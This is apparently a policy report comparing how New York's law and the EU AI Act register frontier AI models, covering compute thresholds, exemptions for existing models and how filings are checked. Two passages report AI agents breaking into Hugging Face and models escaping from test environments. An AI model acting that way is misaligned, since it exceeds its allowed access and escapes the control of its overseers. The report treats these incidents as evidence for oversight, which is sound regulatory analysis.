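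Training compute is a less reliable guide to ability than it used to be. GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) than the model before it, according to an Epoch estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Developers can also improve a model by letting it use more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or generating many answers and choosing one. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this might reduce the training needed for an ability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. New York and the EU do not count the compute a model uses to answer users.

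Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies. An office can check revenue against a company's accounts, but it usually has to trust the developer's own figure for compute. Revenue measures past sales, however, so it misses the well-funded start-ups that the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 is meant to catch. A company can also have high revenue without developing AI, so a revenue threshold only works alongside a compute threshold.

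Capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about, but nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained and tested it. Registering models by capability would also give developers another reason to test less thoroughly. The Commission's power to designate models partly solves this for the EU. New York cannot add a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

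### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI's total of 33 models above 10^25 is probably too low even for mid-2025. Epoch found another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. For eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no compute figure and judged them to be above the threshold from their performance and the hardware their developers had. Some of these eight could also be above 10^26. The two models with estimates above that level were Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

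As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3. Public data cannot show whether developers have stopped making their training runs much larger or have stopped publishing enough information for outsiders to estimate them.

When a developer does not publish the size of its model and dataset, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing the model above the EU threshold. In its wider database, Epoch AI labels estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

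Kumar and Manning forecast how these numbers will grow. They project how much compute the world will use for AI, estimate the share that goes into training, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the cumulative number of released models, with 90% ranges.

| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
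|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI projects a similar number, about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Kumar and Manning report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they fitted it to data from those years, so this is a weak test.

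If the forecasts are roughly right, the number of models above the EU's threshold will double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The number of New York registrants should grow much more slowly, because the same few companies will probably train most of the new models.

### Modified and distilled models

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that somebody else trained. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25.

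If a modifier cannot estimate how much compute the original model took, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, the modifier's limit would be six times lower because the original developer had kept its figure secret.

The one-third rule keeps nearly all fine-tuning out of the EU's system, including some that matters for safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

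New York's law has no such fraction. Later training counts towards a model's compute, but the text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A bank that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has a frontier model on its servers, but has used almost none of that compute itself. The natural reading is that the bank is not a frontier developer.

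That reading leaves a gap when two companies share the training. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, but neither company has used that much, so possibly neither has to register. In the EU, the second company would clearly have to notify because it used far more than a third of the original compute.

Distillation raises a similar problem, because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The version of New York's law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The replacement definition does not mention distillation. Under the EU Act's recitals, generating synthetic training data counts towards a model's compute, which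 should include producing the teacher's outputs. The recitals do not mention the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

Distillation matters less to a register of developers when a company distils its own models, because the company is already on the register. A distilled model is most likely to go unregistered when another company makes it, perhaps by sending many questions to the original model through its public service.

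### Internal, frequently updated and foreign models

McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment, so their registry would not cover a model that never leaves its developer. The EU Act's recitals likewise exclude models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. New York's duty is wider because developing or operating a model triggers it. But some of that activity must take place in New York, so a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only in California would not have to register for that model. A hardware register could at least show that the company had the chips.

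A registry can handle frequent updates by covering all versions of a model with one entry. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and any later changes by the same provider count as part of the same model. A provider that updated a model every three weeks for a year would have about 17 versions but would notify the Commission once. But the last version may be much more capable than the one the provider described, so a registry using this rule also needs its entries updated regularly. Updates also complicate exemptions for older models.

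Both New York and the EU cover developers abroad if they offer their models locally. The EU also requires most providers outside the bloc to appoint a representative inside it. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, and another company builds the model into a product sold there, EU guidelines treat the second company as the provider. New York does not transfer the duty this way.

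Neither registry covers a model offered only in China. As Kumar and Manning point out, a global count of models above a threshold therefore overstates the number that any one government can require developers to register. A registry could include every model that the law requires and still omit some of the world's most capable models.

### Four firms under two laws

Four hypothetical firms offer their models in both New York and the EU. Alder is an established AI company, and Birch is a well-funded start-up that publishes its models' weights. Cedar is a large electronics group with a modest AI division. Dogwood has trained Birch's model further and sells business software based on the result.

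| Firm | Training compute | Group revenue last year | Must register in New York? | Must notify in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^26 | $9 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $120 million | No, revenue too low | Yes |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^25 | $40 billion | No, compute too low | Yes |
| Dogwood | 5 × 10^24, added to Birch's model | $3 billion | Probably not, since Birch did most of the training | No, far below a third of Birch's compute |

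New York's register would need to list only Alder, while the EU would need three notifications. Birch is the most important omission from New York's register. Its model used half as much compute as Alder's, and anyone can download it. Birch must still publish transparency reports, but because it isn't on the register, the state has no reminder to check for them.

Small changes would alter these results. If Dogwood had used 8 × 10^25 operations (40% of Birch's compute), it would have to notify the Commission as the provider of a new model. In New York it would probably still be exempt, because it would not have used 10^26 operations itself. If Alder bought a controlling stake in Birch, their revenues would count together and Birch would have to register, even though its model had not changed.

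## Treating models that existed before the rule

When a registration duty takes effect, developers already have models in use. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU's threshold around the time the EU's duties began in August 2025. New York's duty begins on 1 January 2027, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will have released 24 models above its threshold by then. Legislators have to decide whether developers must register these existing models and, if so, by when.

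Grandfathering means exempting products that existed before a rule, either wholly or on conditions. The usual argument for it is that compliance can be expensive for products built under different rules. The owner of an old power station, for example, may need to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to meet a new emissions limit. This argument is much weaker for registration, because the developer does not have to change the model and filling in a form costs about the same whatever the model's age. A better argument is that a developer may no longer have full records of how it trained a model three years ago, but that justifies a shorter form for old models rather than an exemption.

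An exemption also makes coverage look better than it is, because coverage counts only the models that the law requires developers to register. Suppose 77 models exceed the EU's threshold at the end of 2026, as Kumar and Manning forecast, and the 33 older ones do not yet have to be notified. If developers notify the other 44, coverage is 100%, but the Commission's record contains only 57% of the models. (The true share would differ, since some of the 77 are not sold in the EU.)

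### The options

The simplest treatment is to exempt existing models permanently. Their developers avoid the work of filing, and customers who have built products on them face no disruption. However, the government never gets a record of these models, and developers have a reason to release a model just before the cut-off date, perhaps with less testing than they had planned, and then keep improving it instead of starting a new one.

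The EU AI Act comes close to this for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In July 2026, EU legislators moved the cut-off for this exemption from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they chose fixed dates over the Commission's proposal to wait for technical standards and guidance. Firms therefore know the last day on which they can release an exempt system, and the postponement has permanently enlarged the exempt group by giving them at least 16 more months to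 do so.

Legislators can instead make the exemption conditional on registration. Holders can keep a product that doesn't meet the new standards if they register it within a set period. The federal government offered this in 2023 to owners of pistols fitted with stabilising braces. This approach gives the authority a list and holders legal certainty, but the products remain as dangerous as before, and some holders will not register. Manufacturers may also rush to produce and register as many items as possible before the period ends. For AI, the condition could be a short entry giving the model's name, its developer, its approximate training compute and where people can obtain it, without requiring new tests.

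A transition period gives everyone a fixed time to comply in full. Developers and the authority can both spread out the work, particularly if the authority staggers the deadlines, as EU chemicals law did. In the meantime, the authority may know nothing about the older models. Many firms will file at the last moment or lobby for an extension, and some will withdraw a product shortly before the deadline to avoid filing. Withdrawal is a particular problem for AI because developers often replace the models they sell as online services within a year or two. A two-year transition can therefore permanently exempt such a model.

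McKernon and colleagues would avoid registering existing models by setting the threshold just above the most capable ones already deployed. They reasoned in 2024 that existing models had not caused major harm, so a registry could start with the next generation and spare developers retrospective paperwork. Their example thresholds would exclude every model deployed before January 2024. A model would need an entry if its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or if it used at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running. The data threshold was roughly six times the size of the largest training dataset known at the time, which had about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens.

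Developers of existing models gain most from this approach. They have no reason to rush out a release, because coverage depends on a model's size rather than its date, but they do have a reason to train new models just below the threshold. The premise is also less convincing now. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a registry that covered only models larger than those then in existence would have had no entry for the ones behind the attack. A legislator who applied the same approach now would have to set the compute threshold above 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The registry would then miss any newer model that achieved more with less compute.

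With no exemption, every model or developer above the threshold must register from the first day. This gives the authority the most complete record and places the same duties on new entrants and established firms. However, established firms have the extra work of sorting out their older models, and some may break the law by overlooking the deadline. Others may withdraw a little-used model instead of registering it. Allowing no exemption is reasonable when the duty is only to file a form.

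### The two-year transition in the EU

Under Article 111(3) of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments left these dates unchanged; they are the same in Osborne Clarke's text as in the version the Commission quoted a year earlier. The amendments also added a much shorter transition for systems that generate images, sound, video or text. Those on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate transparency rule.

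The deadline in Article 111(3) covers all of a provider's obligations under the Act, which should include notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Until August 2027, the Commission may therefore have no notification of a model that millions of Europeans use. It can still ask the provider questions or learn about the model from public sources.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also reduce what providers of older models will eventually have to do. Providers need not retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data where that is impossible. If they have lost information about the training data, or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, they can say so and explain why. A registry could likewise accept "unknown" as an answer for old models, as long as the developer gives a reason.

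There is little evidence so far that developers time their releases to benefit from the transition. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, when releasing it a week earlier could have given the company two more years to comply. This is only one case, though, and a company that does not expect a penalty for breaking a new rule has little reason to rush a release to avoid it. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that neither OpenAI for GPT-5 nor Google for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, published a meaningful summary of its training data, which the Act requires for new models.

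### When an update ends the exemption

Most developers keep changing a model after its release, so a rule based on the release date needs a test for when an old model becomes a new one. Because the Commission's guidelines count a provider's own later changes as part of the same model, the transition covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On this reading, a provider could update a June 2025 model every month until August 2027 without losing the extra time to comply.

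Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) is more cautious, noting that the Act does not clearly address updates to older models. The law firm thinks the guidelines support the argument that these updated models keep their transition period, but it advises providers to weigh all the available documents. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

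In earlier working documents, the Commission considered a stricter test, under which an update by the original provider would have created a new model if the update used more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the final version applies this test only to other companies that modify the model.

A hypothetical developer, Elm, illustrates how much a model's treatment depends on the test. In June 2025, Elm releases Elm 1, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, in the EU. In March 2026, it releases an update, Elm 1.5, after training the same model with another 1 × 10^25 operations. In September 2026, it releases Elm 2, which has its own pretraining run of 9 × 10^25 operations, approved by Elm on 1 February 2026.

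| Model | Released | Notification due under the guidelines | Notification due if an update above one third counted as a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm 1 | June 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Elm 1.5 | March 2026 | 2 August 2027, as part of Elm 1 | Within two weeks of Elm knowing how much compute the update would use |
| Elm 2 | September 2026 | 15 February 2026 | 15 February 2026 |

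The rule is easy to apply to Elm 2 because it is a new model and Elm knew from its plans that the training run would exceed the threshold. Elm should therefore notify the Commission about Elm 2 seven months before releasing it, and almost 18 months before it has to do so for Elm 1, which is already on sale.

The status of Elm 1.5 is much less clear. Its additional training used half as much compute as the original training, so it would have been a new model under the abandoned test. Under the guidelines it is still Elm 1, unless the additional training was itself a "large pre-training run". The guidelines define that as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities, but they give no figure for how large it must be. If Elm used the extra compute to teach the model to follow instructions better, the update looks like ordinary later development.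 If Elm trained the model on a large new collection of text to broaden its knowledge, the Commission could argue that this was a second foundational run. Elm could reply that a model can have only one foundational run, and that the additional training built on it.

The answer would also change if another company had made the update. A third of Elm 1's compute is about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, so a company that used 1 × 10^25 would become the provider of the modified model. Clifford Chance concludes that the Act's rules should then apply to that company without the transition period. The same change to Elm 1 could therefore require a notification in 2026 or 2027, depending on who made it. Before the guidelines came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons called a similar outcome "farcical" in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, because someone could sue the company that modified a model while the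 original developer remained protected.

The more important weakness is that compute is a poor measure of how much an update changes a model. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports that some institutions have quickly changed what open-weight models can do by fine-tuning them, even with fairly small datasets. Under the guidelines, even an advance like the one from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, which reasons at length before answering, would not end the transition if the same company made both models.

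McKernon and colleagues suggest a test that could be adapted for this purpose. A new version needs a full entry if it exceeds the most capable earlier versions by a set amount, such as 20% in size, or if it comes out more than about three years after the first registration. For any other version, the developer reports only the name. If the 20% limit also applied to total training compute, Elm 1.5 would need a full entry because its total is 50% higher than Elm 1's. A minor update in April 2026 would need only its name reported. The authority would at least know that both versions existed, which the EU's rule does not guarantee before August 2027.

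### Existing models in New York

New York's registration duty, in section 1428, has no exemption for existing models. A company that released a model in 2025 and still offers it to New Yorkers on 1 January 2027 must register, even if it never trains another. The burden is small because each company files a single statement.

A company that has shut down all its frontier models before then, and is not developing more, would probably have nothing to register. Later training counts towards a model's compute, so updates can also bring an old model under the law, the opposite of their effect in the EU. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is below New York's threshold, but another 2 × 10^25 would take it above.

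The state's transparency rules treat older models much more leniently. They require reports only for new or substantially modified models, so a model already deployed on 1 January 2027 needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, this exempts about 24 models at the outset. Some of those released in 2026 will already have a similar report under California's SB 53, and many developers publish such reports voluntarily.

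The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the section of the law on these reports, does not define a substantial modification. Large frontier developers must instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Companies can therefore use different criteria, such as a rise in test scores or a change of name. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can at least compare these criteria and criticise lax ones. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not have to publish a framework, so they can make the same decision without disclosing how.

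New York's register could be a complete list of companies from its first day, while the public record of models fills up only gradually. If DIGIT uses the registration form to ask companies about their models, it should also ask about older models they still offer.

### Chemicals, machine guns and tobacco

American law has dealt in several fields with products that existed long before the rules covering them. The three cases below all involved rules that went well beyond registration, so they are a better guide to how firms and owners respond to exemptions than to how many would fill in a simple form.

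**Chemicals.** The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The agency compiled an inventory of about 62,000 chemicals already in commercial use, which manufacturers could continue making without any review. The EPA could demand tests or restrict a chemical on the inventory only after justifying the action. In more than 30 years, it required testing for about 200 chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. One of the five was asbestos, and a court overturned most of the EPA's ban on it in 1991.

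The inventory was useful as a record of which chemicals existed, but it gradually went out of date. Companies added new chemicals, nobody removed old ones, and by the 2010s it had more than 85,000 entries. In 2016 Congress ordered an update, and companies had to tell the EPA which chemicals they had made, imported or processed in the ten years to June 2016. In February 2019 the agency announced that 40,655 of the 86,228 chemicals on the inventory, or 47%, were active. Companies must notify the EPA before making or importing any of the others.

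A registry of AI models would go out of date far sooner, because developers replace models within years rather than decades. New York's two-year renewal should remove companies that have left the field. A registry of models would need an equivalent check, perhaps the twice-yearly confirmation that McKernon and colleagues propose. The EPA did very little about existing chemicals for a long time, which is a reason to be wary of permanent exemptions from safety duties. It is a weaker reason to oppose exempting old models from detailed filings, provided they still appear on the list.

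Federal law has required machine guns to be registered since 1934. On 19 May 1986 President Reagan signed a law that closed the register to new civilian entries. People could still keep or sell machine guns that were already lawfully registered. The House of Representatives had approved the closure on 10 April, which left manufacturers 39 days to make and register more.

At the start of 2016 there were about 490,000 machine guns on the register. Private citizens could buy and sell roughly 176,000 of these, while the rest were restricted mainly to government agencies, manufacturers and dealers. Because the supply is fixed, a rifle that sold for about $1,000 in the mid-1980s can now cost $30,000 or more. Existing owners gained most from the exemption, and they have a strong reason to keep their papers in order, since an unregistered machine gun is illegal to own and cannot be legally sold.

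This incentive does not apply to weapons made outside the system. Police recovered 5,454 devices for converting ordinary guns into machine guns between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years. A closed register can therefore track the exempt items well but miss most of the new danger.

The price effect would not carry over to AI either. Registered machine guns are valuable because nobody can lawfully make more, but anyone with an open-weight model can copy it at almost no cost. Exempt models would never become scarce, so their holders would gain nothing from keeping a registration up to date.

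**Tobacco.** When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco in June 2009, it exempted products that were on the market on 15 February 2007, the day members introduced the bill. Using a past date prevented companies from gaining the exemption by launching products during the debate. But Congress also let companies keep selling any product launched by 22 March 2011 if they applied by then to show that it was substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA received more than 3,000 such applications by that deadline, and the products could stay on sale while it reviewed the applications.

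The 2007 date had a harsher effect on e-cigarettes, which were almost unknown in the United States then. When the FDA extended its rules to them in August 2016, hardly any qualified for the exemption, so each needed the agency's authorisation. The FDA let those already on sale stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. The application deadline changed several times, and a court eventually forced the agency to bring it forward. By 9 September 2020, companies had applied for more than 6.5 million products, about 4.5 million of them from a single firm.

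By June 2023 the FDA had authorised 23 e-cigarette products and devices, but sales data showed more than 9,000 different devices on the American market, almost three times as many as in 2020. Many came from overseas manufacturers that had never been part of the transition. The number of authorised products reached 39 in July 2025. Altria, a cigarette company that competes with the illegal sellers, estimated that unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes made up more than 60% of the market.

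Applications would not overwhelm an AI registry in the same way, because the registry would accept any complete filing and only a few dozen developers work at the frontier. The comparison is closer for modified versions of open-weight models, which thousands of companies and individuals produce. For those, how the rule treats existing models may matter less than whether anyone stops the distribution of unregistered ones.

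The choice of cut-off date is the most useful part of the tobacco case for AI. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its transition covers models released up to a year and a day later, so any developer that read the Act had ample time to release a model before the cut-off. If legislators want to treat older models more leniently, they can set the cut-off at the date they introduce the bill. Developers may object that they could not have known what the final law would require. That is a serious objection to backdating expensive safety standards, but a weak one when developers only have to file a description of the model.

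### Open-weight models

An exemption for a closed model usually matters less over time, because the developer eventually replaces the model and switches it off. If a serious flaw appears before then, the developer can correct the model or withdraw it the same day.

None of this works for an open-weight model. Even if the Commission orders a recall, the developer cannot carry it out. Downloaded copies can also become more dangerous after the cut-off date, since their holders can fine-tune them, connect them to new software or let them reason for longer. An exemption based on what a model could do in 2025 may therefore cover a much more capable system in 2030.

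The exemption also affects models that others derive from the original. Because of the EU's one-third rule, the Commission might not receive a notification for the original until August 2027, and might never receive one for hundreds of modified versions.

A rush to beat the cut-off would also do more lasting harm with open-weight models than with closed ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model it released too hastily, or a regulator can make it do so, but neither can recall published weights. Legislators should therefore be especially reluctant to give open-weight developers a reason to publish by a particular day.

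The authority can learn a good deal about an open-weight model without the developer's help. It can download and test the model, count its parameters and often find a technical report describing the training. Exempting a closed model may deprive the authority of more information, particularly if the developer uses the model only internally. Registering an open-weight model would not give the government control over the copies, but it would provide a named contact who knows how the developer trained the model and can help warn hosts and users about a flaw. Information about the training becomes harder to get as staff leave, and there may be nobody left to ask if the company closes.

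New York's law does not exempt existing models, but it still has a gap because its duty depends on developing, deploying or operating a model. A company that published weights in 2025 and still offers them for download on 1 January 2027 is presumably deploying the model. If it removes the download page in December 2026, it could argue that it is no longer doing any of the three, although other websites may still host the files. A registry could avoid this by requiring an entry from anyone who has ever published the weights of a model above the threshold. A short form due within a few months would be enough for these few companies, and they could leave blanks where the records no longer exist.

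## What registrants must file and how filings are checked

A registry entry can be as short as a company's name and telephone number or as long as a technical report. A longer entry gives officials more information, but it takes more work to check and is more damaging if stolen. New York requires very little information. The EU requires a lot but leaves most of it with the developer. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers file a detailed description of each model.

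### Three levels of documentation

New York's disclosure statement is about the company. Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the preceding five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, and most large listed companies have no such owner.

An official could use this statement to serve legal papers on the company or call one of its three named contacts in an emergency, but not to identify which of the company's models was involved in an incident.

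The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation for each model and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, data, compute and energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must also include their test methods and results. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not if they have systemic risk.

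The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, turns these requirements into a questionnaire. Each item has a label showing who may receive it, so a company building on a model can learn its approximate size, but only the authorities can obtain more sensitive details. Signatories to the code keep the form for ten years after the model's release. They also send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk.

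An official could use the form to compare how two developers trained their models or where their data came from. But the official has to know a model exists before asking for its form, so the documentation is little help in finding models that nobody has notified.

McKernon and colleagues would put most of this information into the registry itself. Developers would report parameters and training compute to within 10%, and the number of training tokens to within 5%. They would select from a list the types of data they trained on, such as images of people or genetic data, without naming the sources. They would describe the architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not enough to copy it. They would also report the results of any tests they had run and explain how they monitor the model after release.

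If researchers found that a certain kind of biological data made models dangerous, an official could search the registry and list every model trained on it the same afternoon. But the entries would not show which of two models was safer. McKernon and colleagues would not require any particular test, so the developers might have tested for different things.

| Information | New York's disclosure statement | EU documentation | McKernon and colleagues' proposal |
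|---|---|---|---|
| Company and contacts | Filed | In the form, which the provider keeps | Filed |
| Owners | Filed, above 5% or 50% | Not required | Not listed |
| Training compute | Not required | In the form | Filed, to within 10% |
| Training data | Not required | In the form, plus a public summary | Filed (types and amount only) |
| Architecture | Not required | In the form | Filed in outline |
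| Security of the weights | Not required | In the safety report, for models with systemic risk | Filed |
| Test results | Not required | In the documentation and safety report, for models with systemic risk | Filed, for tests already run |

### Keeping entries up to date

New York's two-year renewal should reveal a new address or owner, but it will rarely reveal a change in the technology because the statement contains no technical information. The twice-yearly review that McKernon and colleagues propose would do better, although a developer can confirm an old entry without reading it.

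Developers also revise their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to testing models and say what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that have signed the EU code must send each new version to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why it changed.

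*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much a reader can learn from developers' own accounts of these changes. Zhu collected the public frameworks of 12 developers and compared successive versions from the seven that had published more than one. Developers had published accounts of eight of the revisions, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they named only the general kind of commitment that had changed, without saying what the change was or in which direction it went.

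Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, deleted the figure "2x" from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Claude models did much of the classification, and no one other than Zhu checked it. The models often disagreed with Zhu's final coding about whether an account described a change fully or only partly, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction. A registry with structured entries could automate part of this by comparing each new entry with the last.

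### What to publish and what to keep confidential

McKernon and colleagues would keep the whole registry confidential, except for a search page where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a particular model. They worry that technical details could be misused, and that they could help competitors catch up and encourage a race. They also expect a confidential registry to be quicker to set up because developers would resist it less.

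Companies make a similar argument about trade secrets. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* explains that developers regard the way they select and process training data as a "secret recipe" that detailed public summaries could reveal. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records law to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The state publishes only anonymised annual summaries.

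Confidentiality depends on the government's ability to protect the filings. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. Partly for this reason, they would leave data centre locations out of the registry. Not collecting information is the most dependable protection, because it then can't be stolen from the registry. For everything else, they suggest following established security standards.

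The best argument for publication is that outsiders can find errors and omissions. Because the EU requires training-data summaries to be public, researchers were able to discover that leading developers had not published them. They could not have discovered a missing Model Documentation Form, which does not have to be public. A registry could keep some of this benefit at little risk by publishing each model's name, its developer, the date of the last update and a list of the fields left blank. It would have to exclude unreleased models, whose existence may be secret.

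### How a filing can be wrong and how to check it

A developer can file on time and still leave fields blank, answer vaguely or give false figures. It can also give wrong information without knowing it, which penalties for lying do not prevent. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the European Commission still did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

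The easiest check is for software to reject forms with empty fields. This catches careless omissions, but a developer can pass by typing anything in them.

Software can also check whether the answers are consistent. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. If a developer reports 4 × 10^11 parameters, 3 × 10^13 tokens and 2 × 10^25 operations, the first two figures imply about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the office should ask the developer to explain the difference. New York's statement contains no figures that an official could compare in this way.

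A margin of error in reported compute could let a developer avoid registering a model that is just over the threshold. If a model's true training compute is 1.03 × 10^26 operations, its developer could report 9.5 × 10^25, which is within the 10% margin that McKernon and colleagues allow but below New York's threshold. The law could prevent this by also requiring registration when the reported figure is up to 10% below the threshold.

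Officials can compare the filing with what the developer has published. This works best when different people wrote the two documents for different purposes. In California, a developer's existing model cards (descriptions published with its models) can count as its transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). When a model card serves as the report, agreement between the two would show very little. Outside estimates of compute, such as Epoch AI's, are also too rough to confirm a reported figure to within 10%.

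The office would need the developer's records, such as training logs or cloud invoices, to verify compute. The Commission can require providers to produce documents. Section 1428 allows New York to penalise false information, but it does not specifically allow DIGIT to inspect records.

Outside evaluation is the most demanding check. If a provider's information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. An evaluator can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or refuses dangerous requests, but it is much harder to work out from a finished model what data the developer used. Evaluation therefore cannot replace access to records.

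People disagree about how much of this checking is necessary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers could understate the risks of internal models if no outsider can check their reports, but argues that they have little incentive to mislead because regulators could use the written record against them if their claims turned out to be false. By contrast, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for providing "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. A written record deters lying only if developers expect somebody to discover the truth, and for a model that never leaves the company, that may require an employee to speak out.

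### What AI developers have disclosed so far

The clearest evidence on missing filings concerns the public summary of training content, which the EU requires for each new general-purpose model. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for these summaries through search engines, model pages and company websites. By 20 January 2026 they had found four, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss Apertus models, the Polish model Bielik and Bria AI's image model. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

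The researchers also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. They scored all five documents against 242 criteria, such as whether the provider had given its contact details and described its data sources clearly. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Where the form called for details of public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

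These scores measure how well developers filled in the form, not whether their answers were true. The sample is also tiny, and some of the models did not yet need a summary. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish one. The absence of leading developers is harder to excuse, since several had released new models after the duty began. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argue that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what small open-source teams have managed. That is a fair reply to complaints about paperwork, but a company that trained on copyrighted books may find the form easy to complete and still worry about how a court would treat its answers.

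The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026 and used it within weeks. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent binding requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance. The companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they were following copyright rules. Because this group excludes companies in talks, the total number without summaries may have been higher. The AI Office also sent separate questions about security and outside testing to developers of some of the most advanced models.

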